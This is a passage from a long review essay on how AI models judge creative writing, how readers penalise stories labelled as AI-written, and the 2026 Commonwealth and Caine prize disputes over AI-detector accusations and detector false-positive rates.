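A negative b means the judge leans towards the more predictable story. If training had made the models prefer predictable stories, b should have become more negative. For OLMo-2 it fell from −0.057 to −0.069, which changes the chance of choosing a story by about half a percentage point in a typical pair. For Zephyr it rose from +0.024 to +0.076, a shift towards less predictable stories. Ten prompts are too few to rule out a shift of about 5 percentage points towards predictable stories in the pairs that differed most.

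This is evidence about what training adds, but it doesn't show that the judges were neutral. OLMo-2's base model already leaned slightly towards predictable stories. Each pair also compared stories from different training stages, so a preference for less predictable stories would look much the same as a dislike of stories from later stages.

Nik Khah and Bahreini tried to separate predictability from quality by getting one model to write less predictable stories that were equally good. Asking for improbable stories had no clear effect. Making the model's word choice more random made the stories less predictable but also damaged the writing. One story described a river on a map and then explained why the map didn't show it. The two researchers read eight pairs of stories without knowing which story in each pair was more predictable, and preferred the more predictable one in six. A judge that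 favours predictable text may therefore sometimes be right.

### Why the word "creative" failed

The researchers first checked that each judge could distinguish a story from the same words in random order. When asked which text was "better", every version chose the real story at least 88% of the time.

When asked which text was "more creative", the base models still passed, with 95% for OLMo-2 and 88% for Zephyr, but every later version failed. OLMo-2's later versions scored 47% or 48%, mostly because they answered "A" whichever text came first. After supervised fine-tuning, Zephyr chose the scrambled words 87% of the time. Nik Khah and Bahreini suggest that this model treated "creative" as "unusual", whether or not the text made sense.

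These are small models, with 7 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), and larger ones may well pass this easy test. But the result is a reason to test a question on deliberately ruined stories before using it to rank good ones, because a judge can confidently answer a question about creativity while responding mainly to strangeness, length or position.

### Whether AI judges favour AI writing

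Tutone, Franceschelli and Musolesi (2026), in *The Limits of Automatic Evaluation of Creativity in Large Language Models*, report a strong preference for AI writing. They collected 100 human stories from a Reddit writing forum and 100 stories by five recent models. People and one open model rated the stories from 1 to 5 on eleven qualities without being told who wrote them.

People rated the human and AI stories similarly, with average creativity scores of 3.16 and 3.27. The only statistically significant differences were in authenticity and elaboration, where AI stories scored higher. The AI judge scored AI stories higher on all eleven qualities and gave every AI story a perfect 5 on six of them. Its rankings of the human stories agreed only weakly with people's, with a Kendall's tau of 0.31 for elaboration, 0.23 for creativity and 0.01 for surprise.

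Tutone and colleagues call this a systematic bias, but the judge may mostly have exaggerated a difference that people also saw. People gave the AI stories slightly higher averages on ten of the eleven qualities. The judge also gave the human stories an average of 4.90 out of 5 for creativity, which left little room to rank them. A forced choice between stories would have tested its preferences better. *Frontier models need only one text* found that models can often recognise AI prose, so the judge may also have known which stories were written by AI.

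Other evidence suggests that AI judges have no general preference for predictable text. In *Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* (2026), AI judges preferred reasoning models' stories to those of the comparison models, even though the reasoning models' stories were less predictable. Perplexity, the exponential of the surprise score, is higher for less predictable text, and it averaged 16.3 for GPT-5's stories and 9.5 for GPT-4o's. AI judges may often favor features that accompany predictability, such as fluency and detail, rather than predictability itself.

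### Surprise in professional prose

Professional fiction is much less predictable to models than their own writing. Sui (2026), in *LLMs Exhibit Significantly Lower Uncertainty in Creative Writing Than Professional Writers*, gave 28 models the openings of stories from *The New Yorker* and from workshops for skilled writers, then compared the author's next sentence with one the model wrote. The author's sentence was typically two to four times as surprising, measured by the model's own probabilities, and post-training widened the gap in most model families.

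Part of this gap is inevitable because a model assigns high probability to its own choices. Sui therefore relied mainly on a measure of how strongly the earlier text predicts the next sentence. Human sentences were less predictable on this measure too.

Surprise is more weakly linked to quality than Sui's conclusion suggests. The correlations averaged 0.07 for human text and 0.11 for model text, so surprise accounted for at most about 1% of the variation in quality. The quality scores also came from a reward model trained on experts' preferences, so the result partly reflects how an AI judge scores writing.

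In *Death of the Novel(ty)*, Saakyan, Kim and colleagues (2025) asked 26 professional writers to mark phrases in human and AI passages. They counted a phrase as creative if the writer found it original and it made sense both alone and in context. The quarter of phrases with the rarest word combinations failed this test in about 91% of judgements. One writer thought GPT-5's "in a whisper that embarrassed the chairs" didn't work in its passage. Another praised a human author's "Even when you're here, you're not here", which uses ordinary words.

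Saakyan and colleagues also found that leading models did much better than chance at identifying phrases that experts considered original. The models were worse at spotting phrases that didn't fit their context. This would be a serious weakness in an editor, who has to tell original phrases from ones that don't make sense.

### How AI judges respond to an AI label

Haverals and Martin (2025), in *Everyone Prefers Human Writers, Including AI*, compared how author labels affect people's and AI models' judgments of writing. They used Raymond Queneau's *Exercises in Style*, which retells one incident on a bus in 99 styles. GPT-4 wrote its own versions for 30 of the styles. The judges, 556 people and 13 models, chose which version better matched the named style, with no author labels, correct labels or swapped labels.

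| Judges | AI version chosen: no labels | True labels | Reversed labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 55.3% | 47.8% | 61.5% |
| AI models | 49.4% | 29.8% | 64.1% |

Swapping the labels moved people's choices by 13.7 percentage points and the models' choices by 34.3. All 13 models were more sensitive to the labels than people were on average. The models' bias persisted when the labels were simply "AI-authored" and "Human-authored", so Queneau's fame doesn't explain it. It also appeared when 14 models judged one another's versions.

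In the Cockney exercise, the models chose GPT-4's version in 9 of 39 trials with true labels and 35 of 39 with reversed ones. The reasons they gave also changed with the labels. Models praised the heavy phonetic spelling in the human version when the labels were true, but one called the same text "nearly incomprehensible" when they were reversed.

Another exercise bans the letter "e", but GPT-4's version used it nine times. Models chose that version in 29% of trials when it was correctly labelled and in 64% when it was labelled as human-written. People were less likely to choose it when it was labelled as human-written, though only about 30 people judged it under each labelling. People seem to have relied on the text more than the models did when the rule was easy to check.

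The task was to match a style, which is narrower than judging quality, and the models date from 2025 or earlier. Haverals and Martin suggest that the models absorbed a human prejudice from their training data. That seems plausible, but it doesn't explain why the effect is so much larger in models than in people. The models may have learned more from what people write about AI art than from how people react when they read it.

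### Average taste and individual taste

So far, "human taste" has meant a majority vote or an average rating. But lay readers in the contest with trained writers barely agreed with one another, so it is hard to say what a model should match.

Suppose 65% of readers prefer story A to story B. A judge that always picks the majority's favourite will match a random reader 65% of the time. Two random readers will agree only if both choose A or both choose B, which happens 0.65² + 0.35² = 54.5% of the time. The judge therefore predicts a reader's choice better than another reader does, even without any information about individual taste.

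In *EuroExec* (2026), a study of business decisions, an AI judge's scores correlated more strongly with people's scores than people's scores did with one another. The researchers warned that the judge exaggerated the gap between good and bad answers and missed the variety of human opinion. *When Agreement Hides Disagreement* (2026) found that pooling people's ratings of software texts often made AI judges appear to match or surpass humans.

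Disagreement among readers also limits how well a judge of majority taste can predict individual choices. If the two options are equally popular overall, the agreement measure kappa equals the average squared lead of the majority, where a 65–35 split is a lead of 0.3. Even a perfect judge of majority taste can then match individual readers at most (1 + √kappa) / 2 of the time. In that contest, this ceiling is 64% to 75% for lay readers, depending on the question and the kind of AI text, and 82% to 91% for experts. A score of 60% could therefore be quite good for predicting lay readers but poor for predicting experts.

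These findings may mean that models lack taste. Their judgments are often close to chance when both texts are competent, their verdicts change when the order of the texts changes, and the reasons they give change to suit a text's label. Alternatively, models may have learned an average taste. They rate damaged prose lower, often favour the fluent writing that lay readers also like, and, like people, rate writing lower when it is labelled as AI-written.

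The second reading explains more of the evidence, but only for large differences in quality. GPT-5.2 often changed its choice when the order of the stories was swapped, which an average reader would not do. Modarres, Tourajmehr and colleagues (2026), in *CLIN*, found a similar limit when seven models rated short Persian literary texts. For human-written texts, the models' ratings had a correlation with people's average ratings of 0.40 for originality and 0.07 for attractiveness. People may disagree most about what is attractive, which would make their average rating unreliable.

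A better test would give the AI judge a reader's past choices and check whether it predicted that reader's next choice more accurately than guessing the majority's favourite would. Success would show that models can learn an individual's taste, which would matter more to a bookseller or an editor than agreement with the average reader.

Even if an AI judge often agrees with people, that may not be enough to make it useful for training. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026) found that the creative-writing judges that did better on preference tests were worse at guiding a writing model's training. The model's stories also became more alike in style with both kinds of judge tested.

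## Short stories and poems with true and false author labels

One of the trained writers who lost to AI in a blind contest said that people buy a book expecting another mind behind it. Researchers have tested this idea by putting true and false author labels on stories and poems. Readers in these experiments usually rate a text a few per cent lower when they think AI wrote it. The main experiment on whether they would also pay less for it was too small to settle the question.

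### Poems in 2024

Brian Porter and Edouard Machery published an early version of this result in 2024, in *AI-generated poetry is indistinguishable from human-written poetry and is rated more favorably*. Participants rated poems lower when told that AI had generated them, but they rated the poems AI had actually generated higher than those of famous poets.

Porter attributed this to the average reader's preference for poems that are easier to understand. According to Dataconomy, participants often took the difficult lines of famous poets as a sign of AI, and the plainness of the AI poems as a sign of a human author. The mistake is understandable, because most of the participants seldom read poetry, and a reader who can't make sense of a line can't easily tell whether a poet meant something by it or a model produced nonsense. The study is now mainly of historical interest because models have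 improved a great deal, but later experiments with stories have found the same two effects.

### Six stories under two labels

Sydney Sears and Deena Skolnick Weisberg of Villanova University ran the four-group experiment in *Bot or not*. The final version, published in *Judgment and Decision Making* in 2026, has 1,682 participants in its main experiment, up from 1,498 in the preprint. They used three stories by human authors and three by ChatGPT on similar themes, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *AI-Generated Stories Beat Human-Written Ones on Quality Ratings, Study Finds*. Each participant rated one story for quality and for how absorbing it was.

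Il Foglio's *If the stories written by AI are more in line with readers’ tastes* (2026) reports that the AI stories scored 6% higher than the human ones for quality and 8% higher for engagement, and that believing a person had written the story added another 3%. The table shows the approximate combined effect on quality, with a human story labeled as AI set at 100 and the label assumed to matter equally for both kinds of story.

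| | Label says human | Label says AI |
|---|---|---|
| AI story | 109 | 106 |
| Human story | 103 | 100 |

With honest labels, the AI story leads the human story by 106 to 103, whereas the human song came out ahead in the earlier example. The origin effect is about twice the label effect for stories, so honest labels narrow the AI story's lead without reversing it. AI stories labeled as human got the highest ratings, as The Star's *People cannot tell whether short stories are generated by AI* (2026) also reports.

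The 3% may understate how much readers care about authorship, because some of them may not have believed the label. Suppose the label raised the average reader's belief that a person wrote the story from 20% to 80%, rather than from 0% to 100%. The 3% would then be only 60% of the value readers place on a human author, and the full value would be 5%. Responses to the label also varied, with participants who had more positive views of AI giving higher ratings to stories with an AI label.

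Weisberg speculated that people liked the AI stories because they were clearer, more direct and easier to process. The AI versions usually stated their themes outright, while the human authors left readers to infer them from what the characters said and did. This fits Porter's explanation for the poems and the comments of lay judges in the contest with trained writers, who mostly praised prose that flowed well. Researchers could test Weisberg's idea by adding a plain statement of the theme to each human story and checking whether its ratings rose.

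### Guessing which story is human

In two follow-up experiments, 905 other people each read a human story and a ChatGPT story on the same theme, then guessed which one a person had written. They were right 52% of the time in one experiment and 39% in the other. The preprint correctly describes this as no better than chance, but random guessing would rarely give a result below 43%, even with only 200 participants. Most readers in the experiment with the lower score seem to have noticed a difference between the stories and drawn the wrong conclusion from it.

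Readers may have assumed that the story they preferred was the human one. Chen, Zhu and Zheng propose that people treat their own enjoyment as evidence of a human maker, which would lead to this mistake. The poetry readers who took clarity as a sign of a human author seem to have made a similar one. If so, a blind comparison can overstate AI's appeal. Sears and Weisberg's main experiment largely avoids this problem because every participant saw a label.

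People who reported more experience with AI guessed better, while those who reported expertise in fiction did not. Having read a lot of chatbot output may help more with this task than knowing good prose.

### Sixteen attempts to remove the penalty

In *The Artificial Intelligence Disclosure Penalty*, Raj, Berg and Seamans studied the effect of author labels. Between March 2023 and June 2024, they ran 16 experiments with 27,491 participants, looking for conditions in which readers would stop rating writing lower when it was labeled as AI-written. ChatGPT wrote all the texts except those in the last experiment. The researchers told some participants that AI had written the text and others that a person had. In most experiments, they described this person only as "a participant in a prior study", so the human label didn't suggest a famous author.

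In the University of Michigan's *Lit bots beware*, labeling a text as AI-written lowered its ratings by an average of 6.2%. That is about twice the label effect in Sears and Weisberg's experiment, and would be enough to cancel the 6% lead that the AI stories in that experiment had on quality.

| What the researchers varied | Participants | Effect on the penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Poems in the first or third person | 1,342 | Depended on perspective for enjoyment, but not clearly for creativity or quality |
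| Poetry or prose, with positive, negative or neutral emotion | 2,755 | No significant change |
| Stories in the first or third person | 2,753 | No significant change |
| Human, animal or alien characters | 2,739 | Smaller with aliens for creativity and enjoyment |
| The same again, with robots added | 3,510 | No reduction with aliens; larger with animals for creativity and quality |
| Judging the text as art or for objective quality | 3,590 | No significant change |
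| Reading an article about AI's emotional or cognitive abilities first | 1,526 | No significant change |
| Neutral or humanising details about the author, or AI described as a tool | 1,799 | No significant change from the details; readers also marked down a person using an AI tool |
| Giving the AI a name, a gender and a picture | 864 | Larger for appeal |
| Two further tests of a humanised AI | 909 and 908 | No significant change |
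| Measuring mixed feelings, with and without a humanised AI | 423 and 1,280 | Lower appeal as before, but no more mixed feelings |
| A person and AI working together | 856 and 665 | About the same penalty as for AI alone |
| The same labels on prize-winning human stories | 1,572 | The same penalty as for AI alone |

The few promising results did not replicate. Alien characters seemed to reduce the penalty, but the next experiment found no reduction. Giving the AI a name and a picture seemed to increase the penalty, but two further experiments found no difference. With so many comparisons, a few were bound to look significant by chance, so repeating them was sensible.

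A result of "no significant change" doesn't rule out a fairly large change. In the biggest experiment, the AI label lowered a text's rating by 0.45 points when participants judged its objective quality and by 0.40 points when they judged it as art. Allowing for sampling error, asking participants to judge a text as art could have reduced the penalty by up to 0.22 points, or nearly half. Most of the other experiments were smaller and less precise. These experiments are therefore strong evidence that the penalty exists for many kinds of text, but weaker evidence that nothing reduces it.

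In the last experiment, people each read one of five stories that had won a *Writer's Digest* competition between 2018 and 2022. Compared with the human label, an AI label lowered a story's appeal by 0.393 points, and a label saying that a person had used an AI model lowered it by 0.390. Readers might therefore penalize a writer who admits to using AI as much as one who generated the whole story. But readers weren't told what the AI had done, and they might react differently to a writer who said that AI had only checked the spelling.

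Raj and colleagues think readers mark AI writing down because it seems less authentic. Whenever they measured perceived authenticity, statistically holding it constant removed the label effect. In one experiment the penalty fell from 0.42 points to 0.02. But in that experiment the penalty also disappeared when they held constant how much participants liked the author, or how well participants thought the author understood human feelings. The same people gave all these ratings after seeing the label, and a reader who dislikes the idea of an AI story may give it low marks on everything. Authenticity is a sensible explanation, but these data can't separate it from several others.

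In the largest of the sixteen experiments, three stories by ChatGPT differed from one another by up to 6% in average appeal, which is as large as the quality gap between Sears and Weisberg's human and AI stories. Sears and Weisberg had enough readers (1,682) to measure their six stories quite precisely, but with only three stories on each side, a different choice of stories could easily have shrunk or reversed the gap.

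The University of Florida's *People Hate Stories They Think Were Written by AI* (2024) describes an earlier experiment with different stories, in which ChatGPT's were nearly as good as human ones but less engaging. Sears and Weisberg, by contrast, found the AI stories more engaging. The AI label lowered ratings in both experiments, so the evidence for the label effect is much firmer than the evidence that readers prefer AI stories. In Dolan's *People consistently devalue creative writing generated by artificial intelligence* (2026), Raj says that the sixteen experiments do not address the quality of AI writing.

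### Paying for the end of a story

In December 2024, Abel and Johnson tested whether the penalty extends to money and time. Their 654 participants, all in the United States, read a short biography of the acclaimed author Jason Brown and then a story that GPT-4 had written in his style. In the story, a professor struggling to finish a novel learns that a student has used AI to get ideas for a fiction assignment. Abel and Johnson told half the participants that ChatGPT had written the story. They told the others nothing more, so those participants had good reason to think Brown had written it.

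The story stopped just as the professor began to reply to the student. Participants then bid money from their bonus, and minutes they would spend typing, to read the ending. They also rated the story on seven qualities.

The AI label lowered the combined rating by 0.28 standard deviations. If ratings follow a bell curve, a random reader who saw the human label would rate the story higher than a random reader who saw the AI label 58% of the time. Ratings fell most, by about 0.8 points out of 10, for how authentic the narrator sounded and whether the story deserved a place in a top literary journal. Interest in the characters' struggles fell by less than half as much.

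The amount participants were willing to give up hardly changed. The last column of the table shows the range of true differences compatible with the data.

| Measure | Average with human label | Difference with AI label | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Money for the ending | 18.0 cents | −0.2 cents | −2.8 to +2.3 |
| Typing for the ending | 2.34 minutes | −0.04 minutes | −0.29 to +0.21 |
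| Time reading the first part | 162 seconds | −4 seconds | −17 to +9 |

Afterwards, Abel and Johnson asked whether participants would have bid differently if the story had come from the other kind of author. About 62% said no, and 36.6% said they would pay more for human writing. In this second group, 81% said that human writing was more meaningful and 64% said that they cared about writers' livelihoods. Those in this group who saw the AI label rated the story half a standard deviation lower than those who saw the human label, but bid about the same amount.

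Some results suggest that the label affected how people read. About 80% of the AI group remembered who had spoken a particular line, compared with 86% of the human group, although the two groups spent about the same time reading. The AI group was also about eight percentage points more likely to expect the professor to use AI for his own writing.

### Whether the lower ratings and unchanged bids conflict

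Summarizing the result for a general audience, Johnson (2025) wrote that people say they prefer human stories but mostly spend as much time and money on AI ones. That may be right, but the experiment can't show it, because ratings fell too little to imply much of a fall in bids.

Abel and Johnson found that participants who rated the story one standard deviation higher bid 4.8 cents more for the ending. The AI label lowered ratings by 0.28 standard deviations, so if this affected bids as any other drop in ratings would, bids should have fallen by 0.28 × 4.8 = 1.3 cents, or about 7%. They actually fell by 0.2 cents, but the confidence interval extends to a fall of 2.8 cents, so the data are compatible with both no fall and the full 1.3 cents. An experiment would need about 4,800 participants to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of that size.

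The same problem affects the people who said they would pay more for human writing. Their ratings imply a fall of about 2.4 cents, which could easily have gone undetected with only about 240 people.

In one of the sixteen label experiments, Raj and colleagues also gave 864 participants a real choice, letting them give up a ten-cent bonus to read another text. The AI label made no significant difference to how many did. Here too, the expected difference was tiny. The label's correlation with appeal was −0.15, and the correlation between appeal and giving up the bonus was about 0.23 (assuming that people who liked the text were more willing to pay). If the label affected the choice only by making the text less appealing, its correlation with paying should have been the product of those two figures, about −0.03. It was −0.04, which is consistent with that prediction but indistinguishable from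 zero in a sample this small.

The label could still change ratings more than behaviour. The ratings covered authenticity and literary merit, while someone bidding for an ending may mainly want to know what happens. A reader can decide that an AI story doesn't belong in a literary journal and still be curious about the professor's reply. Some participants may also have given low ratings to protest against AI.

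Abel and Johnson's method of collecting bids may also have hidden a real difference. Participants answered on a slider that started at the middle value, which could have pulled both groups towards the same number. They also bid halfway through the story, after becoming involved in it, so the bids could miss the reluctance of people who would never open an AI novel in a shop. Abel and Johnson acknowledge this and point out that the groups had similar reading times, even though participants chose how long to spend from the first line. But the researchers paid them to take part, so reading time is a weak substitute for the decision to start a book.

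### Paid readers, older models and rival books

All these experiments on money and labels recruited people through Prolific, where participants read what researchers assign them. People who buy a lot of fiction choose their own books, often because they already like the author. Abel and Johnson found no significant difference between people who read more than about four books a year and those who read fewer. But the margin of error on that comparison was about five cents either way, on an average bid of 18 cents, so keen readers could care quite a lot more about human authorship without this experiment detecting it.

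A newer model would probably write better stories than ChatGPT did for these experiments, which could increase the origin effect in AI's favour. The label effect depends less on the model, because both groups read the same text. The best evidence for this is that an AI label lowered the appeal of prize-winning human stories by 0.39 points, about as much as it lowered the appeal of ChatGPT's own stories, so better writing did not seem to reduce the label's effect.

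Attitudes to AI could have changed since 2024, however, and whether the penalty will persist is an open question, according to the University of Michigan. Sears and Weisberg found a smaller effect, which might be an early sign that the penalty is shrinking, but they used different stories and questions, so the two figures are hard to compare.

The most serious gap is that participants never chose between two books. Suppose a reader has time for only one novel and would pay up to £8.00 for a human-written one or £7.90 for an AI-written one. In an experiment like Abel and Johnson's, the amounts she would pay would differ by about 1%, probably too little to detect. But if both novels cost £6 in a bookshop, she would always choose the human one, unless the AI novel's price fell to £5. A small premium for human work could therefore decide most sales when prices are equal but very few when AI books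 are cheaper.

Sales data come closer to this choice but are harder to interpret. Holloway's *AI-Generated Stories Outperform Human Writing in Reader Ratings* describes a study of more than 14,000 self-published titles by Tuhin Chakrabarty, who also worked on the contest with trained writers. Titles with signs of AI generation sold less than human-written ones. Buyers may have recognised and avoided the AI writing. But people who generate books quickly may also spend less on editing, covers and advertising, which could reduce sales even if no buyer suspected AI.

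## The 2026 Commonwealth Short Story Prize and the question of proof

In the experiments on author labels, the researchers knew who had written each text, but prize organisers don't have that information. In 2026, the organisers of at least three literary prizes had to decide whether a person had written a story or novel, and many readers decided for themselves before the organisers had finished investigating.

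### The allegation and the review

The Commonwealth Short Story Prize is an annual competition for unpublished fiction from the Commonwealth, a group of mostly former British colonies. It drew 7,806 entries in 2026, according to Repeating Islands' *Jamir Nazir wins 2026 Commonwealth Short Story Prize following AI review* (2026). In mid-May the Commonwealth Foundation, which runs the prize, announced five regional winners, and the British literary magazine *Granta* published their stories online. The Caribbean winner was "The Serpent in the Grove" by the Trinidadian writer Jamir Nazir.

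On 18 May, people on social media began to allege that AI had written Nazir's story. According to Global Voices' *The serpent in the code* (2026), their evidence was mainly the story's many dashes, its frequent "not this, but that" descriptions, and a result from Pangram, a commercial AI detector, which labelled it 100% AI-generated. Nazir denied using AI. He said that detectors give false positives on polished human prose, and that he dictates to speech-to-text software because health problems prevent him from typing for long. He later described working on his phone, a few lines at a time, through six or seven drafts.

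According to The Week's *AI row casts a shadow over literary prize*, all entrants had confirmed that their work was their own. The Foundation at first said it had to operate on trust. *Granta* asked Claude whether AI had been involved. Rausing (2026), the magazine's publisher, wrote that Claude's answer leaned towards AI involvement but also identified passages with odd, specific details that models rarely produce. She thought the truth might never be known, and that the accusations might reflect AI bias.

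The Foundation then spent a month on a review. Its staff talked to all five regional winners about how they worked, examined drafts, time-stamped documents and notes, and consulted the judges. They didn't use AI detectors because of concerns about consent and ownership of unpublished work. On 22 June its director-general announced that the Foundation had found that AI was not used to write the winning stories (Farook, *2026 Commonwealth Short Story Prize Update*, 2026). Nazir won the overall prize on 30 June (Scroll.in, *Jamir Nazir wins 2026 Commonwealth Short Story Prize*, 2026).

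*Granta* had ended the partnership by then. ITWeb Africa reported that the magazine's board no longer wanted to publish work over which it had no editorial control, although the magazine kept the stories online. That reason doesn't contradict the Foundation's finding.

### The Caine Prize and *Shy Girl*

In October the Zimbabwean writer Simbarashe Steyn Kundizeza won the Caine Prize for African Writing with "The Blue Fighter", about a father whose passion for exotic fish deepens his family's money troubles. Days later, *The Atlantic* reported that Pangram had flagged almost the whole story. Kundizeza denied using AI and said the story drew on his own family's life.

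The prize's trustees opened a month-long review. Its organisers interviewed Kundizeza, the judges and the magazine that had first published the story, and an independent digital forensics investigator analysed the metadata of his drafts. The Caine Prize's *Press* page lists as evidence four separate draft documents, up to 27 hours of writing and editing, and a writing process that ran from April to June 2025. The review found no evidence of generative AI, and the award stood.

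Publishers face the same problem with more money at stake. A few months before the Commonwealth dispute, Hachette Book Group cancelled the horror novel *Shy Girl* after allegations of AI use, which the author denies. Good Morning America mentioned the case in its coverage of Nazir. The cancellation is weak evidence about who wrote the book, since a publisher can cancel a book because controversy has made it hard to sell.

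### What the dispute shows about taste

At least seven people read each winning story during the judging. Louise Doughty, who chaired the panel, called Nazir's story original, poetic and deeply moving. After the allegation, other accomplished writers said it was bad. Kevin Jared Hosein, a former regional winner, thought its metaphors served neither the characters nor the plot. Marlon James, who won the Booker Prize, told people to forget about AI and mocked one of its similes.

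If the Foundation is right, many confident readers mistook a person's prose for a machine's. That would fit the guessing experiments, in which people scored at or below chance. It would also mean that dashes and "not this, but that" are poor evidence of AI writing, which is unsurprising, since models learned both from human writers.

A critic who rejects the Foundation's finding has to accept that an expert panel preferred AI prose to thousands of human stories, which is hard to reconcile with the belief that AI fiction is obviously bad. Even so, one AI-written winner would be weak evidence about AI fiction in general. If AI wrote 10% of the entries to a prize and they were as good as the rest, the chance of at least one AI story among five winners would be 1 − 0.9⁵, or 41%. A panel also chooses from the best entries in a large pool, and those could be excellent even if the average AI entry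 was dull.

Some evidence that juries can like AI-assisted work is less disputed. In Fortune (2026), a memoirist who says he wrote his book with AI reports that it won an award from independent publishers and scored 9.5 out of 10 in another contest. Some readers wrote that they felt scammed, though AI may not be the only reason, because the book opens with a promise to lie to them.

Some critics blamed the judges' taste. Lina Abushouk, quoted by Global Voices, argued that literary institutions reward such a fixed idea of "authentic" postcolonial prose that a model could reproduce it. Kejera (2026), who made the shortlist in 2020, tested a version of this charge in *Write Me a Commonwealth Story* by rereading every winning story since 2012. Most have reflective characters and little plot, and they tend to make their point within two paragraphs, which suits volunteers who have to read hundreds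 of entries quickly. But the winners also included magical realism, a story told backwards and a futuristic dystopia, and Kejera concluded that they were hardly formulaic. This is one reader's judgement, but it draws on more evidence than most of the complaints, which were based on a single winner.

### Reading under suspicion

In *Texts that Slither*, Livingstone says she hated Nazir's story, which she read already knowing the Pangram result. It reminded her of academic texts whose paragraphs seem to make a point but don't. A critic in the New Statesman (2026) thought the story failed at irony, as he thinks all AI writing does. Some people even treated Nazir's publicity photograph as evidence, although a photograph can't show who wrote a story.

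These readers might have disliked the story anyway, but they were looking for faults that would explain a score, and almost any literary story has some. They could count any odd image against it, much as the poetry readers took difficult lines as a sign of AI. In the earlier value model, the accusation made readers think it less likely that a person wrote the story but didn't change the story's quality.

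The dispute can't show how large this effect was, because the judges and the later critics differed in their taste and reasons for reading as well as in what they believed about who wrote the story. People who liked the story also had less reason to post about it. The experiment that put random labels on prizewinning human stories is better evidence that people like a story less when they believe AI wrote it. The effect could be larger in a public scandal, where readers also feel that someone has cheated, or smaller among people who distrust detectors.

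A finding in the writer's favour doesn't fully undo the damage. Kundizeza told NPR (*A Zimbabwean writer won a prestigious literary award*, 2026) that some people still hold on to the Pangram score, and that anyone who argues with it looks "anti-tech".

### What a detector score means

A detector such as Pangram is a model trained on examples of human and AI text to estimate which kind a new text resembles. It has no access to how the text was produced, so its usefulness depends on how often it catches AI text and how often it wrongly flags human text (the false-positive rate).

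On both measures, current detectors do very well on standard tests. *Frontier models need only one text* reports that Pangram and Google's Gemini 4 Carbon each caught 97% of fully AI-generated texts. Of 9,687 English texts known to be written by humans, Gemini flagged one as AI-generated and Pangram flagged none, so Pangram's false-positive rate on texts like these is probably below 0.03%.

The tests covered student essays, news, academic writing, web text and some fiction, and a rate averaged over all of them may not hold for Caribbean or African literary stories. Past prizewinners provide a more relevant check. Pangram (2026) scanned every regional winner of the Commonwealth prize since 2012 and flagged none of the roughly 65 from before 2025. *The Atlantic* told NPR that Pangram had also rated all 25 previous Caine winners fully human. Most of these roughly 90 stories predate ChatGPT,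 so their human authorship isn't in doubt. This is a good record, but it is still compatible with a false-positive rate of about 3%. The stories were also public, so Pangram's developers may have trained it on some of them.

The difference between 0.03% and 3% has large consequences. If AI wrote a share s of the entries to a competition, the detector catches a share d of those, and it wrongly flags a share f of the human ones, then:

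chance that a flagged entry is AI = (s × d) / (s × d + (1 − s) × f)

Suppose 1% of entries are AI-written and a detector catches 97% of them. If it also wrongly flags 0.03% of human entries, a flagged entry has a 97% chance of being AI-written. If it wrongly flags 3%, that chance falls to about 25%, and about three in four flagged writers are innocent. In a competition with 7,806 entries, all written by humans, the lower rate would produce about two false accusations and the higher rate about 234.

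Even the 97%, or odds of about 33 to 1 in favour of AI, would apply only to an entry about which nobody knew anything else. If an honest writer were 1,000 times as likely as a cheat (an invented figure) to have convincing drafts and discuss them well in an interview, that evidence would change the odds to about 30 to 1 in the writer's favour. So someone can consistently believe that a detector is excellent and that a flagged writer is innocent. The strength of the evidence depends on how often a cheat could get through a review of drafts, which nobody seems to have measured.

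Partial AI use is harder to detect and define than full AI use. The paper's tests count a human text as AI prose if a model has edited it at all, even if only 2% of the words changed. Claude Fable 5.2 correctly classified 81% of these mixed texts, compared with 96.5% of fully AI ones. Pangram, however, labels a text AI-assisted only when the editing passes a threshold. Prize organisers therefore have to decide what AI use they forbid before any score can show that someone broke the rules.

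A clean score also proves little, since detectors missed nearly all the fine-tuned text in the contest with trained writers. Someone determined to cheat can test drafts on a detector until one passes. An honest writer has no reason to do this, so the detector may flag the honest writer instead.

*Frontier models need only one text* says that *Granta* was just a few months early in asking a chatbot. That is a fair point about the method, since general-purpose models' accuracy at recognising AI prose rose from 55% for GPT-4o in 2024 to 94% for Fable 5.2. But the newer models' accuracy doesn't show that an earlier model was right when it answered a different question in May, and the paper notes that the Foundation cleared Nazir.

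### Bias and commercial interest

All the authors accused in the year's prize scandals were nonwhite, according to NPR. Ellah Wakatama, who chairs the Caine Prize, called the pattern racism. *Caine Prize clears Zimbabwean author of AI writing allegations* (Mutsaka, 2026) reports a wider debate on social media about whether accusers unfairly target Black authors.

One possible cause is the software. A 2023 Stanford study found that many detectors often mistook the writing of non-native English speakers for AI text. According to NPR, the study predates Pangram, and most later studies found no such errors by Pangram. But results for language learners may not apply to the many Caribbean and African writers who grew up speaking varieties of English that differ from those of Britain and America.

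The other possible cause is people's choice of what to scan. Suppose a detector wrongly flags one human-written story in 1,000, regardless of who wrote it. If people scan stories by African and Caribbean prizewinners ten times as often as stories by other writers, the prizewinners will face ten times as many false accusations per story. Testing the detector more thoroughly wouldn't reveal this problem. One remedy is to scan every shortlisted work under the same rules, so that scanning wouldn't depend on someone feeling suspicious.

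Detector companies also profit from suspicion. Pangram published its account of scanning the Commonwealth archive on its own website, under an advertisement for its browser extension. According to Kejera, the writers had not expressly permitted the scan. One of the researchers behind *Frontier models need only one text* works at Pangram, and another has been an intern there. These ties are a reason to want independent tests, but the paper also includes a result unfavorable to Pangram. It found that GPT-6.1 Sol, a general-purpose model with similar accuracy, costs $27 per 1,000 documents, against $376 for Pangram.

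### Drafts, certificates and detectors compared

| Kind of proof | Cost | Main weakness | Who carries the burden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Declaration or certificate | Very low | Depends on the writer's honesty | The writer, before publication |
| Drafts, notes and interviews | About a month's review for each of the two prizes | Writers can lose drafts, and cheats can fake them | The writer, usually after an accusation |
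| Detector | Under $2 for a story of 3,400 words | Shows resemblance and can't show how someone wrote the text | The accused, because anyone can run a scan |

The best-known certificate for books is Human Authored, run by the Authors Guild, the leading professional organisation for published writers in the United States. A writer declares that a person wrote the book, apart from minor help such as spell-checking, and may then use the Guild's logo. The scheme is cheap and gives buyers a label to look for. But the logo shows only that the writer was willing to make the declaration, so its value depends on how many dishonest writers would be afraid to make it. The same is true of the confirmation that every Commonwealth entrant gave. A certificate would be more reliable if its issuer sometimes asked to see drafts.

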